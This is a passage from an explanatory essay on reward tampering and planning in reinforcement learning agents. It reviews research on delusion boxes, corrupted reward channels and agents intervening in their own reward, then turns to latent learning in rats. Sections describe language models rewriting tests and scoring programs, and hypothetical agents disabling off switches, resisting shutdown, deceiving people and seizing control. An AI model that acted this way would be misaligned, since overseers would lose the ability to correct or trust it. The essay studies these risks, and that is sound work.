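| Q-learning | Updates to the table | Acts on the old table | Values drift together, or the old favourite locks in | Comes to prefer whatever the signal favours |
| AlphaZero | Results of training games, and the scoring of finished games in the search | Plans as before, provided the scoring rule still works | Estimates flatten and old habits choose the moves | Gets good at a different game |
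| MuZero, or another planner with a learned reward model | Training of the reward model | Plans as before | The ranking fades, starting with what the agent tries | Plans for the wrong thing |
| Planner that applies the reward rule itself | Every imagined step | Plans as before, but loses its ranking if someone makes the rule constant | Equally long plans tie at once | Pursues the wrong thing at once |
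| Policy gradient | Size and direction of parameter changes | Acts as before | No consistent push, but possible drift | Shifts towards the wrong behaviour |

### When the planner's reward is not the designer's

The commenter's claim has some support. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, treats the numbers in a reward function as adjustable parameters of the policy, because a planning algorithm turns the reward function into behaviour. Their program keeps the designer's reward fixed as a measure of success and adjusts a separate reward that the planner uses.

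One experiment compared planning rewards for a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's reward is 1 point per worm. A bird that plans six steps ahead can always foresee reaching the worm, so the designer's reward is enough. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead did worse with that reward. When the planning reward could differ for each combination of observation and action, birds at every planning depth approached the best possible score.

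Then the researchers gave the bird a false map that showed no walls between the corridors. Birds at every planning depth still reached the best score eventually, but learning took more than ten times as long, and those that planned further ahead learned more slowly.

A proof in the paper shows how reward can make up for a bad map. It works for any scores we might want the planner to give its actions. The reward for each action is set to the desired score minus the discounted best score that the map predicts for the next step. The planner adds that discounted score back when it looks ahead, so each action gets the desired score, however wrong the map is. Reward can therefore do work that one would expect the map or the search to do. This supports treating reward as part of the planning system, though not the whole of it, because with a correct map the birds did better the further ahead they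 planned.

This agent has two rewards, the designer's reward and a planning reward, and losing each has a different effect. In the researchers' experiments, every change to the planning reward is a multiple of the designer's reward. If the designer's reward stays at 0, the planning reward stops changing, and the bird keeps planning for worms with the reward it already has. If the planning reward becomes the same everywhere, the bird has no reason to prefer one corridor to another.

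A more familiar way to help a short-sighted planner is to estimate the value of the last situation in each plan. Claude Shannon proposed this for chess in 1950. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared the two methods. They proved that adding an estimate L at the end of a plan has the same effect on its ranking as paying γL(new place) − L(old place) at every step. The intermediate terms cancel, and after H steps the plan has gained

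γᴴL(last place) − L(first place).

All the plans start from the same place, so only the first term can affect the choice.

This is the reward built from heights that Jenner and colleagues studied, which gives every endless path the same return. The last height drops out of an endless path's return because γᴴ shrinks to zero, but it still counts in a plan of fixed length. So a planner with a limited horizon could get zero reward at every step and still rank plans, if it could estimate how good the final situations were. A cup robot that looks only one step ahead would then need no bonus points for entering the hallway, because the hallway's value of 5 is enough to send it through the right door.

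A freely designed reward can do everything that these final estimates can. It can also favour one of two equally long routes to the same place, which would get the same bonus from a final estimate. Sorg and colleagues found that this extra freedom doesn't help if the short horizon is the planner's only flaw, because accurate final estimates already correct it completely. The extra freedom helps planners that make mistakes earlier in the plan, for example because they sample only a few of the possible outcomes.

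Such planners were tested in small mazes with eight pits, where one move in five went astray. Each planner sampled two outcomes per action. At every planning depth, freely designed rewards worked better than estimates of the final situations' value. Even when those estimates were perfect, planners that looked three steps ahead did worse than those that looked one step ahead, because the extra steps added more sampling error than the estimates could correct.

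### Whether trained policies aim at reward

An agent that keeps acting after its reward stops might still be acting to get reward. Whether it is doing so affects what it would do if it learned that the reward had become constant.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that trained agents will mostly not aim at reward. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. When the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot press buttons more in future, but training hasn't given it that goal, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to avoid becoming one that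 doesn't. A participant in the 2014 thread had similarly argued that the code that adjusts a network's parameters is there to get the intelligence started and isn't really part of it.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't generally pursue that. And if a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches some goal, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching the goal.

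In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricted his argument to model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. The essay also treats value iteration as an exception. This method keeps a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's current situation, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner replies that real agents don't explore everything, so the theorems that guarantee this result don't apply to them. He also accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, and expects reward to become a secondary aim of generally intelligent agents. Some critics object that restricting the argument to model-free methods leaves out the most important cases, because people use models at least for their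 more serious decisions.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) describes training as a loop in which the model acts, a separate procedure scores what it did, and another procedure alters its parameters before it acts again. The model never receives anything. Ringer compares this to telling a hundred dogs to sit, then breeding from those that do and killing the rest, without giving any of them a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is closer to what happens than the common comparison of giving a dog a biscuit for sitting.

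Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Training had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so the result is easier to explain if reward is a means of selection than if it is an incentive, in which case the agent seems to have wanted coins and then changed its mind.

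Ringer goes too far in concluding that "get more reward" obviously can't be what a model learns to pursue. Even if the model doesn't see the rewards used in training, many games show the score on the screen, and a model that writes software can often see whether its code has passed the tests. A model may also be able to predict its score without seeing it.

Paul Christiano's objection to Turner rests on this possibility. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters, should therefore favour pursuing reward over time. According to a further comment in the discussion, an agent would plausibly learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Another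 participant replied that the match needs to hold only for the first few examples. By then the agent might want to complete the task, get the reward or both, and if it wanted to complete the task and was clever enough, it could act to preserve that goal.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the faulty camera from earlier sometimes counts saucers as cups. A robot that collects only cups scores lower than one that collects whatever the camera counts, so training favours the second robot. If no saucers appear during training, both robots score the same and the reward can't distinguish them. Much therefore depends on how often the score fails to match the task during training, and whether the agent can tell when this happens.

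Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training on varied tasks might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because a widely useful pattern of thought gets reinforced in more situations. Turner considered a similar idea in 2022, that an agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets might have its thoughts about reward strengthened by both tasks. He once argued that agents learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal, but he has since given up that argument because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

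None of these positions requires the agent to receive reward while it is choosing. Turner's robot ranks outcomes by how much rubbish is in the bin. Christiano's ranks them by the reward it predicts, and it can keep predicting after someone has cut the cable. The two robots respond differently if they learn that the reward is now constant. Turner's keeps the same ranking, while Christiano's ranks all plans equally, except where they differ in how long the reward lasts.

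### Planning inside trained networks

Researchers have found planning inside networks that learned by model-free reinforcement learning and receive no reward as an input. The evidence comes mainly from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the level impossible.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. Its memory is laid out like the board and is updated several times before each move. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but it behaved as though it planned. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) recounts that its success rate rose by 4.7% when it received the opening position ten times before moving, which allowed it more computation.

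A large stock of good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type to find out whether it was planning. They counted it as planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

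The researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted the direction in which a box would leave the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's memory holds information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier can't get from the board alone.

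When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

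The strongest evidence came from changing the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added signals to the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. They tested each of the network's three layers separately, using random signals of similar strength for comparison.

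| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Random signals | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random signals varied widely between sets of signals, so the smallest gap, for boxes in layer 1, is less convincing than the rest. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is also weaker than the evidence that it has them, because the former is mostly examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one.

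Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a similar network builds its routes. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan. In a channel for rightward pushes, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. When they repeatedly erased what the plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains only part of the difference.

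The network's connections extend each route one square at a time, so they contain part of a model of how moves change the board. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for another. If two routes move the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Using this understanding, the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

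Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network's ranking of routes doesn't match the reward that trained it. Each step in training subtracted 0.1 points, which should make a long route worth less than a short one, but the numbers in the plan channels don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it grows all its routes at the same speed, and the shorter one connects a box to a target first. By exploiting this, they could make the network take the longer of two routes.

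Both teams' experiments test what happens without reward, though neither team set out to do this. The networks received only the board as input, and their parameters didn't change during the experiments. The board shows which boxes are on targets, so the agent can see whether it is succeeding, but it receives no number marking success as good. Reward had built that preference into the connections during training, and the preference kept guiding plans without further reward. These agents are about as pure as reinforcement learners get in the narrower sense of "pure", because they learned from reward alone. But once their parameters are frozen, they no longer rank routes by reward, so they don't meet the definition on which the slogan depends.

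Sokoban is a small environment, and the DRC's grid-shaped memory suits it unusually well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The evidence for language models is less direct. Bush and colleagues see a parallel in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning and corrects itself as it writes. This evidence is behavioural, like that of Guez and colleagues in 2019. Jack Lindsey and colleagues published explanations of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that these hold only for the particular prompts studied. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal. A language model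 in ordinary use normally gets no reward while it answers, so if it does plan, it must rank its options by something already in its parameters or in the prompt.

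## Agents that can alter their own reward

A cut cable or a jammed counter can disrupt an agent's reward without the agent doing anything, but a skilled enough agent could also interfere with its reward on purpose. It would have to plan the interference while it could still rank outcomes. Its behavior afterwards depends on which part of the reward system it has changed.

### Three things to tamper with

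The cup robot could tamper with its input channel by holding a photograph of cups under the camera. Its reward function would still give one point per cup counted, and its planner would still pick the route with the most points. The robot could instead edit the reward function so that saucers also earn points, or edit the planner's objective so that every imagined route scores MAXINT. Editing the reward function also changes the planner's objective, unless the planner uses a learned reward model.

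An agent can change its reward function and still have one that ranks some plans above others. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a small world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Two stored numbers set the reward at +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, and each number has its own tile that reverses its sign when the agent stands there. Suppose there are two diamonds and five rocks within reach. An agent that leaves both numbers alone can earn at most 2. An agent that first visits the rock tile makes each rock worth +1 and can earn 7. It can still rank its plans after the visit, but most of them involve pushing rocks.

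Whether the agent visits the tile depends on which version of the reward function it uses to score the plan. If it predicts the reward it will actually receive, it expects 7 from visiting the tile and 2 from staying away, so it visits. If it scores the imagined future with its current function, the five rocks make the plan worth 2 − 5 = −3, so it stays away. Some proposed designs rely on this difference. The 2014 commenter who thought thorough tampering would also be more rewarding "as far as the agent's concerned" was assuming an agent that predicts the reward it will receive.

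### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what four idealised agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. The agents resemble AIXI. Each considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by a prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The value of a history h, at time t, is

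v(h) = w(t, |h|) × u(h) + the value of the best next action,

where |h| is the number of steps in the history. The utility function u gives a score to the history, and the horizon function w determines how much a step at that distance counts. The agents differ only in u and w.

In Ring and Orseau's model, everything an agent perceives first passes through a "delusion box", which runs a program that the agent supplies. The box represents any means by which an agent might alter what reaches its sensors. Every action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world beyond it, which they call the inner environment. The box initially passes everything through unchanged.

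| Agent | What gives it utility | Which future steps count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | All, but each counts half as much as the one before | Yes, to fake the observations |
| Prediction seeker | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
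| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out environments that it had thought possible | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learner doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because the box, if it exists, can supply the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

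P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent has switched by the time P passes 0.67. With r̄ = 0.9, it has switched by about 0.91, since an agent that already does well has less to gain. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box, honest behaviour would earn the full reward and a program for the box would earn nothing. If the agent expects honest behaviour to earn 0.5 with or without a box, it switches as soon as P exceeds 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to reach the level at which it switches.

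The goal seeker will use the box at a much lower value of P. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so faked observations satisfy it as fully as real ones, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the agent can fake success in two steps but needs ten to achieve it, it will use the box once P exceeds 2²⁻¹⁰, or 1/256.

A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns what sort of environment it is in. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning everything else about the world. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce something predictable and shuts out the inner environment, which it might fail to predict.

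A knowledge seeker has no use for writing its own observations. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and an observation it wrote itself rules out very little, since it would have seen the same thing in any world with a box. At best it learns from the box that it has one, whereas it can learn from the inner environment which of those worlds it lives in. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already plans with the true environment's probabilities, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It would not deceive itself in this way, but it would collect cups only if it learned something by doing so.

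### When the agent has something to lose

None of these agents can die, so they risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then put each agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

They show that the reinforcement learner matches the survival agent in a special case. The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and makes the box output 0. The agent must also still be able to see what the inner environment sends, including the true reward, after it has overwritten the reward it receives. While the original program is running, its best choice is to set the reward to 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets 1 exactly when its program is intact, which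 is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they behave in the same way.

This argument applies to optimal agents that know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect learning agents to end up doing the same, though they are careful to call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of "theorems" and "proofs". The result agrees with the earlier survival calculation, in which an agent with a constant positive reward that it can lose ranks plans by how long the reward lasts.

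A survival agent has good reason to find out about threats, but it can become too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

The other agents face harder choices. A goal seeker might first make itself safe, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then fake its success. Or it might simply achieve the goal, if that is easier. A prediction seeker has to watch the world to stay alive, but doing so brings prediction errors, so it has an incentive to use the box and stop looking. The knowledge seeker also needs to keep its program intact, because a simpleton can't choose informative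 actions. But staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything, so it never becomes a mere survival agent.

### An agent that can still reason

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the delusion box to human drug use, except that the agent "does not lose its capacity to reason or to receive information from the world". Its reward is a separate part of each observation, so it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world.

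The 2014 commenter had said almost the opposite, that an agent which thoroughly hacked its reward function would in effect lobotomise itself. The two claims concern different kinds of tampering. The box, like the taped button, changes the input channel, so the agent still has a reason to keep the box running. The commenter had in mind the MAXINT edit, which removes that reason.

The agent with the box has little use for its reasoning until something threatens it. While it can't die, every plan that keeps the reward at 1 has the same value, whatever else the agent does in the inner environment, so its only remaining decision is to keep sending the box the same program. Once other things can rewrite its code, it has a planning problem again, possibly a difficult one.

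Given the option, Ring and Orseau's agent would reject the commenter's edit unless the new program happened to keep using the box. In their general formula for agents with changeable code, the original utility function scores every later history, including those in which a new program picks the actions. Valuing everything at MAXINT would not raise that score, and the new program might let the reward drop to 0 because it would have no reason to keep the box running. An agent that predicted what its future evaluator would report, as in the rocks-and-diamonds example, would accept the edit.

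An agent that intends to edit its own objective can still plan until the edit takes effect. If it expects to collect MAXINT at every step for as long as it exists, it has reason to protect itself first. For example, it could disable its off switch before making the edit. Afterward it would have no reason to resist anyone, but it might not need to, because the switch would already be disabled.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the main danger is an AI's preparation for tampering with its own reward. It compares a reward-driven AI to a grizzly bear that performs for fish but has no reason to continue once it finds out where the fish come from. After tampering, the AI would still need to prevent people from switching it off or undoing the change, and it would need a steady supply of electricity and spare parts. To be certain of these, it might take control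 of a large part of human society. Even before it could tamper, the possibility of doing so later would give it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people, and it might earn its ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. The argument assumes an ideal agent that adds up reward to the end of time and can reliably rank long futures.

### Bypassing the clock

*Google may be trying to take over the world* includes an argument that goes further than the MAXINT edit. In this argument, the way an agent tampers with its reward depends on its intelligence. A stupid agent presses the reward button itself, a cleverer one solders the wires together, and a very clever one alters its own memory and processor and reaches "eternal bliss in a finite time". The participant who later called rogue reinforcement learners easy to kill agreed with this argument.

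An agent that clever could alter its own clock, or whatever else keeps its running total of reward, and enter the values that an endless period of reward would have produced. It would then have nothing to gain from more time. The author suggested calling this "wire-clocking". Building defences seemed a worse strategy, because an asteroid might strike before they were ready, or the agent might be in a simulation that someone was about to shut down.

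For this to work, the agent's preferences must depend on time through something the agent can alter. For Ring and Orseau's agents, time is the number of steps in the history. Such an agent could use the delusion box to fake the reading of a wall clock, but this wouldn't change the number of steps. The argument's proponent doubted that learned agents maximise reward, except perhaps theoretical constructs such as AIXI. But AIXI's program runs outside its environment, so AIXI has no counter it could reset.

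The agent must also judge the edit by what the edited counter will report. Suppose the robot has fixed its reward at 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so that keeping the reward for ever is worth 10. Suppose it could instead speed up its counter so that one real step registers as a thousand steps of reward, but someone would switch it off after that step. The edited counter would report a return of almost exactly 10, so an agent that relies on that figure would see almost no loss in being switched off, whereas an agent that counts steps as it does now would expect a return of 1 and refuse the edit.

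Finally, the agent must be sure that the edit is complete and will last. If it thinks there is even a small chance that the old counter will restart, it has some reason to keep existing. So the conclusion that such agents are easy to kill holds only for those that can edit their own reward counter, still trust the counter after editing it, and have no doubt that the edit is complete and permanent.

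### EURISKO

The commenter who denied that a hacked agent could plan cited one precedent, the program EURISKO. Early versions had "allegedly" run into this problem, and the maintainer eventually put the reward function out of the program's reach. The commenter presumed that a smart enough AI could get around that barrier.

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO looked for useful rules of thumb, scored each one for its worth, and could write new rules of its own. It wasn't a reinforcement learner in the sense used in this dispute. In the usual version of the story, one new rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat then protected a small part of the code from changes. If that is what happened, the rule inflated its own score but did not make all the scores equal. EURISKO could still choose between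 its rules, although the inflated score wrongly favored this one. The story is a precedent for a program that corrupts its own scoring, but it doesn't show that such a program loses the ability to plan.

### Rewards that are wrong in some places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats deliberate tampering as one case of a wider problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the true reward. It adds a corruption function to the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learner's world. This function turns the true reward in each situation into the observed reward. In one hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game repeatedly circled a lagoon, hitting the same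 targets, and lost every race.

Everitt and colleagues measured an agent by its regret, the amount of true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. They first showed that if any true reward function could be combined with any form of corruption, no agent can bring its worst-case regret below half of the worst possible. The robot in the shower may suspect that its reward there is false. But if it goes off to bake cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one, and it has no way to find out. They don't find this result surprising, because the assumption removes any connection between observed and true reward.

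They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, making high rewards common and letting the agent stay wherever it liked. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it. In some sets of environments, both still have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. The second agent works out which observed reward is the best sign of a high true reward, and if a corrupt state gives that observed reward, the agent stays there. De Font Reaulx's idea of treating reward as an observation of some underlying value would therefore not be enough for an agent that has no other evidence to check the reward against.

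One remedy is to give the agent a second source of information about reward. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent knows that at most one of them distorts what it learns there. In each room it receives a report on both, and both reports give the first room's value as 0 and the second's as 1. If these values were wrong, both rooms would have to be distorting the reports, so the values must be right. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about each room only while standing in it. It would observe 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, but it would observe the same if both rooms were worth 0 and the second distorted its reward, or if both were worth 1 and the first did.

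An agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state's reward either from a state that is certainly safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt, so that the majority is always right. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations could meet this condition if the agent receives them in the laboratory, and that stories could too, since a story can be told anywhere and describe any state. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's preferences from their actions, is less reliable. Those actions mainly reveal the value of states within easy reach, and the agent may misread them just where it most needs to read them correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that people learn values in all these ways at once, from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

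The other remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the simplified setting, if at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, regret stays below about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested agents on a grid of 25 tiles. Four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. One of them, the softmax agent, is a Q-learner that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values.

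| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent's results varied widely between runs because one of the five tiles that exceed each threshold is corrupt. The agent should therefore settle on a worthless tile about one time in five, which gives an average true reward of about 0.72. With a single goal tile on the grid, its average true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold.

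With γ at 0.9, the Q-learning agent values staying on the corrupt tile at 10 and staying on a goal tile at 9. Corrupting the channel leaves the agent's ranking as definite as before but puts the wrong tile at the top. In this model, corruption happens only on the way to the agent and can't rewrite the agent's own objective, so the model can't produce the collapse that the forum commenter described.

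### Whether an advanced agent would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will probably tamper with its input channel, because its observations can't settle what its goal is. Suppose people send an agent a large reward when they are pleased with the state of the world, and leave it to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and none of its observations could refute this.

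The cup robot could hypothesize that it gets points for cups in the tray, or that it gets points for whatever the camera registers as cups. On every ordinary day, both hypotheses predict the same number of points. Their predictions differ only if the robot does something like putting a photograph of cups under the lens. If it tries this once and gets five points, the result favours the camera hypothesis, and the robot has learned an easier way to get points than walking to the canteen.

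The conclusion rests on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from. It must weigh the benefits and downsides of experiments sensibly, and the decisive experiment must have little downside. It must not begin with a strong bias towards the goal that people intended. Tampering must also be possible with the agent's available actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this condition fails for a simple AI with restricted actions, whereas internet access would make many complicated actions possible. Finally, the conclusion assumes that an advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, in this case the people trying to stop it, at any game that can be won.

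If all this holds, the agent will have a high reward and an intact objective, but people may want to interfere. Its situation will be much like that of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner in a world where it can die. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

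Critics on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, argued that an agent can understand reward without wanting it. A monk might know exactly how to get rich and not care to. In the same way, an agent could build a detailed model of where its reward comes from and use it for a different purpose. The reply in the paper's defence was that an agent that refines its idea of success according to the rewards it sees, and then pursues success, is pursuing reward, whatever its ultimate motive. A critic responded that someone who wants to win a video game honestly doesn't want points that come from cheating, and so will behave differently from a reward maximiser as soon as cheating becomes possible.

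The critics are right that the conclusion doesn't follow from capability alone. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent has no strong bias towards the intended goal. Turner would reject this assumption, since on his account training makes the agent care about rubbish and bins well before it understands the button. The argument is much harder to reject for agents that do treat reward as information about their goal. Everitt and colleagues' agent, which uses reward only as evidence, gets into similar difficulties even though its corrupt state is there from the start and it doesn't need to tamper with anything.

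### Trained models that tamper with their scores

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have described language models that rewrote the tests their code was supposed to pass, or changed the program that timed or scored them. Typically the model then kept working or announced that it had finished. This is to be expected, because the tests and the scoring program are files outside the model, and changing them during a task doesn't change the model's parameters. The model can still plan as well as it could before the tampering, which itself often takes several well-chosen steps.

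During training, however, if a model gets full marks in two of eight attempts by rewriting the tests, it will learn to rewrite them more often, as it would learn any other successful method. Once it does this in all eight attempts, they all earn the same reward, so reward no longer changes the model and it keeps rewriting tests.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most reported examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They expect this to stop being true of sufficiently capable systems, and they set out conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe. They are worried about systems that remain good at planning. The forum commenter's claim is about a system that has edited its own ranking of outcomes, which a model doesn't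 do by rewriting a test file.

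## Animals and people whose reward systems are damaged, bypassed or unused

Experimenters can keep food out of a maze, run current into a rat's brain or breed mice that can't make dopamine, and strokes and poisonings damage related parts of the human brain. These are the closest biological cases to the thought experiment of setting an agent's reward function to MAXINT. None matches it exactly, because no known injury removes reward without also affecting movement, attention or emotion.

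### Rats that explored without food

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment in 1930. They put hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every time and steadily improved. A second group never found food and improved little. The third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' knowledge of the maze didn't show until they had a use for it.

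A simple Q-learner couldn't have caught up so fast. Its table starts at zero, and food at the end of the maze raises only the entry for the last junction on the first run, then the entry before it on the second run, and so on. In a maze with 14 junctions, the first junction gets its first useful number on the fourteenth run. (Programs that replay stored experience between runs can be much quicker.)

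*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) simulates latent learning experiments with an agent that explores without needing reward to learn. For each place and action, the agent estimates how often it will visit every other place, with later visits counting less. When reward appears, it calculates an action's value by multiplying the estimate for each place by the reward there and adding up the results. Suppose the estimate for the goal box is 0.3 if the agent turns left at the start and 0.1 if it turns right. While the box is empty, both turns have a value of zero. Once the agent knows the box contains food worth 5 points, their values become 1.5 and 0.5.

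After exploring for 50 trials without reward, the simulated agents learned faster over the next 50 trials, which had a reward, than agents that had not explored. Exploration helped most when each trial ended at the place where the reward would later be. Menezes and colleagues report that Karn and Munn had found the same in rats. In a similar experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, rats learned to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had first learned a wrong location took longer than untrained rats to find the right one, but did better than them after finding it.

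It is less clear than textbooks suggest that the rats learned without reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists it as an error to claim that these experiments prove this unequivocally. *Tell me why* points out that getting out of the maze was a small reward. That could also explain part of Karn and Munn's result, because the group that did better always left the maze from the place where the food would later be.

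Tolman believed that rats carry a map of their surroundings, but another of his tests of this idea has weaker support. In his sunburst maze, he blocked a familiar winding path to see whether rats would choose a new path pointing straight at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes other evidence that rats look ahead. They pause at a junction and look back and forth before choosing, and the rats that do this most learn best. Damage to the hippocampus abolishes this behavior. People with hippocampal damage also have great difficulty imagining possible futures, so prediction can fail even when the reward system is undamaged.

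The third group's first ten days wouldn't show planning without reward even if they contained no reward. The rats learned the layout, but they started heading for the goal box only after one place had become better than the others.

### Current delivered to the brain
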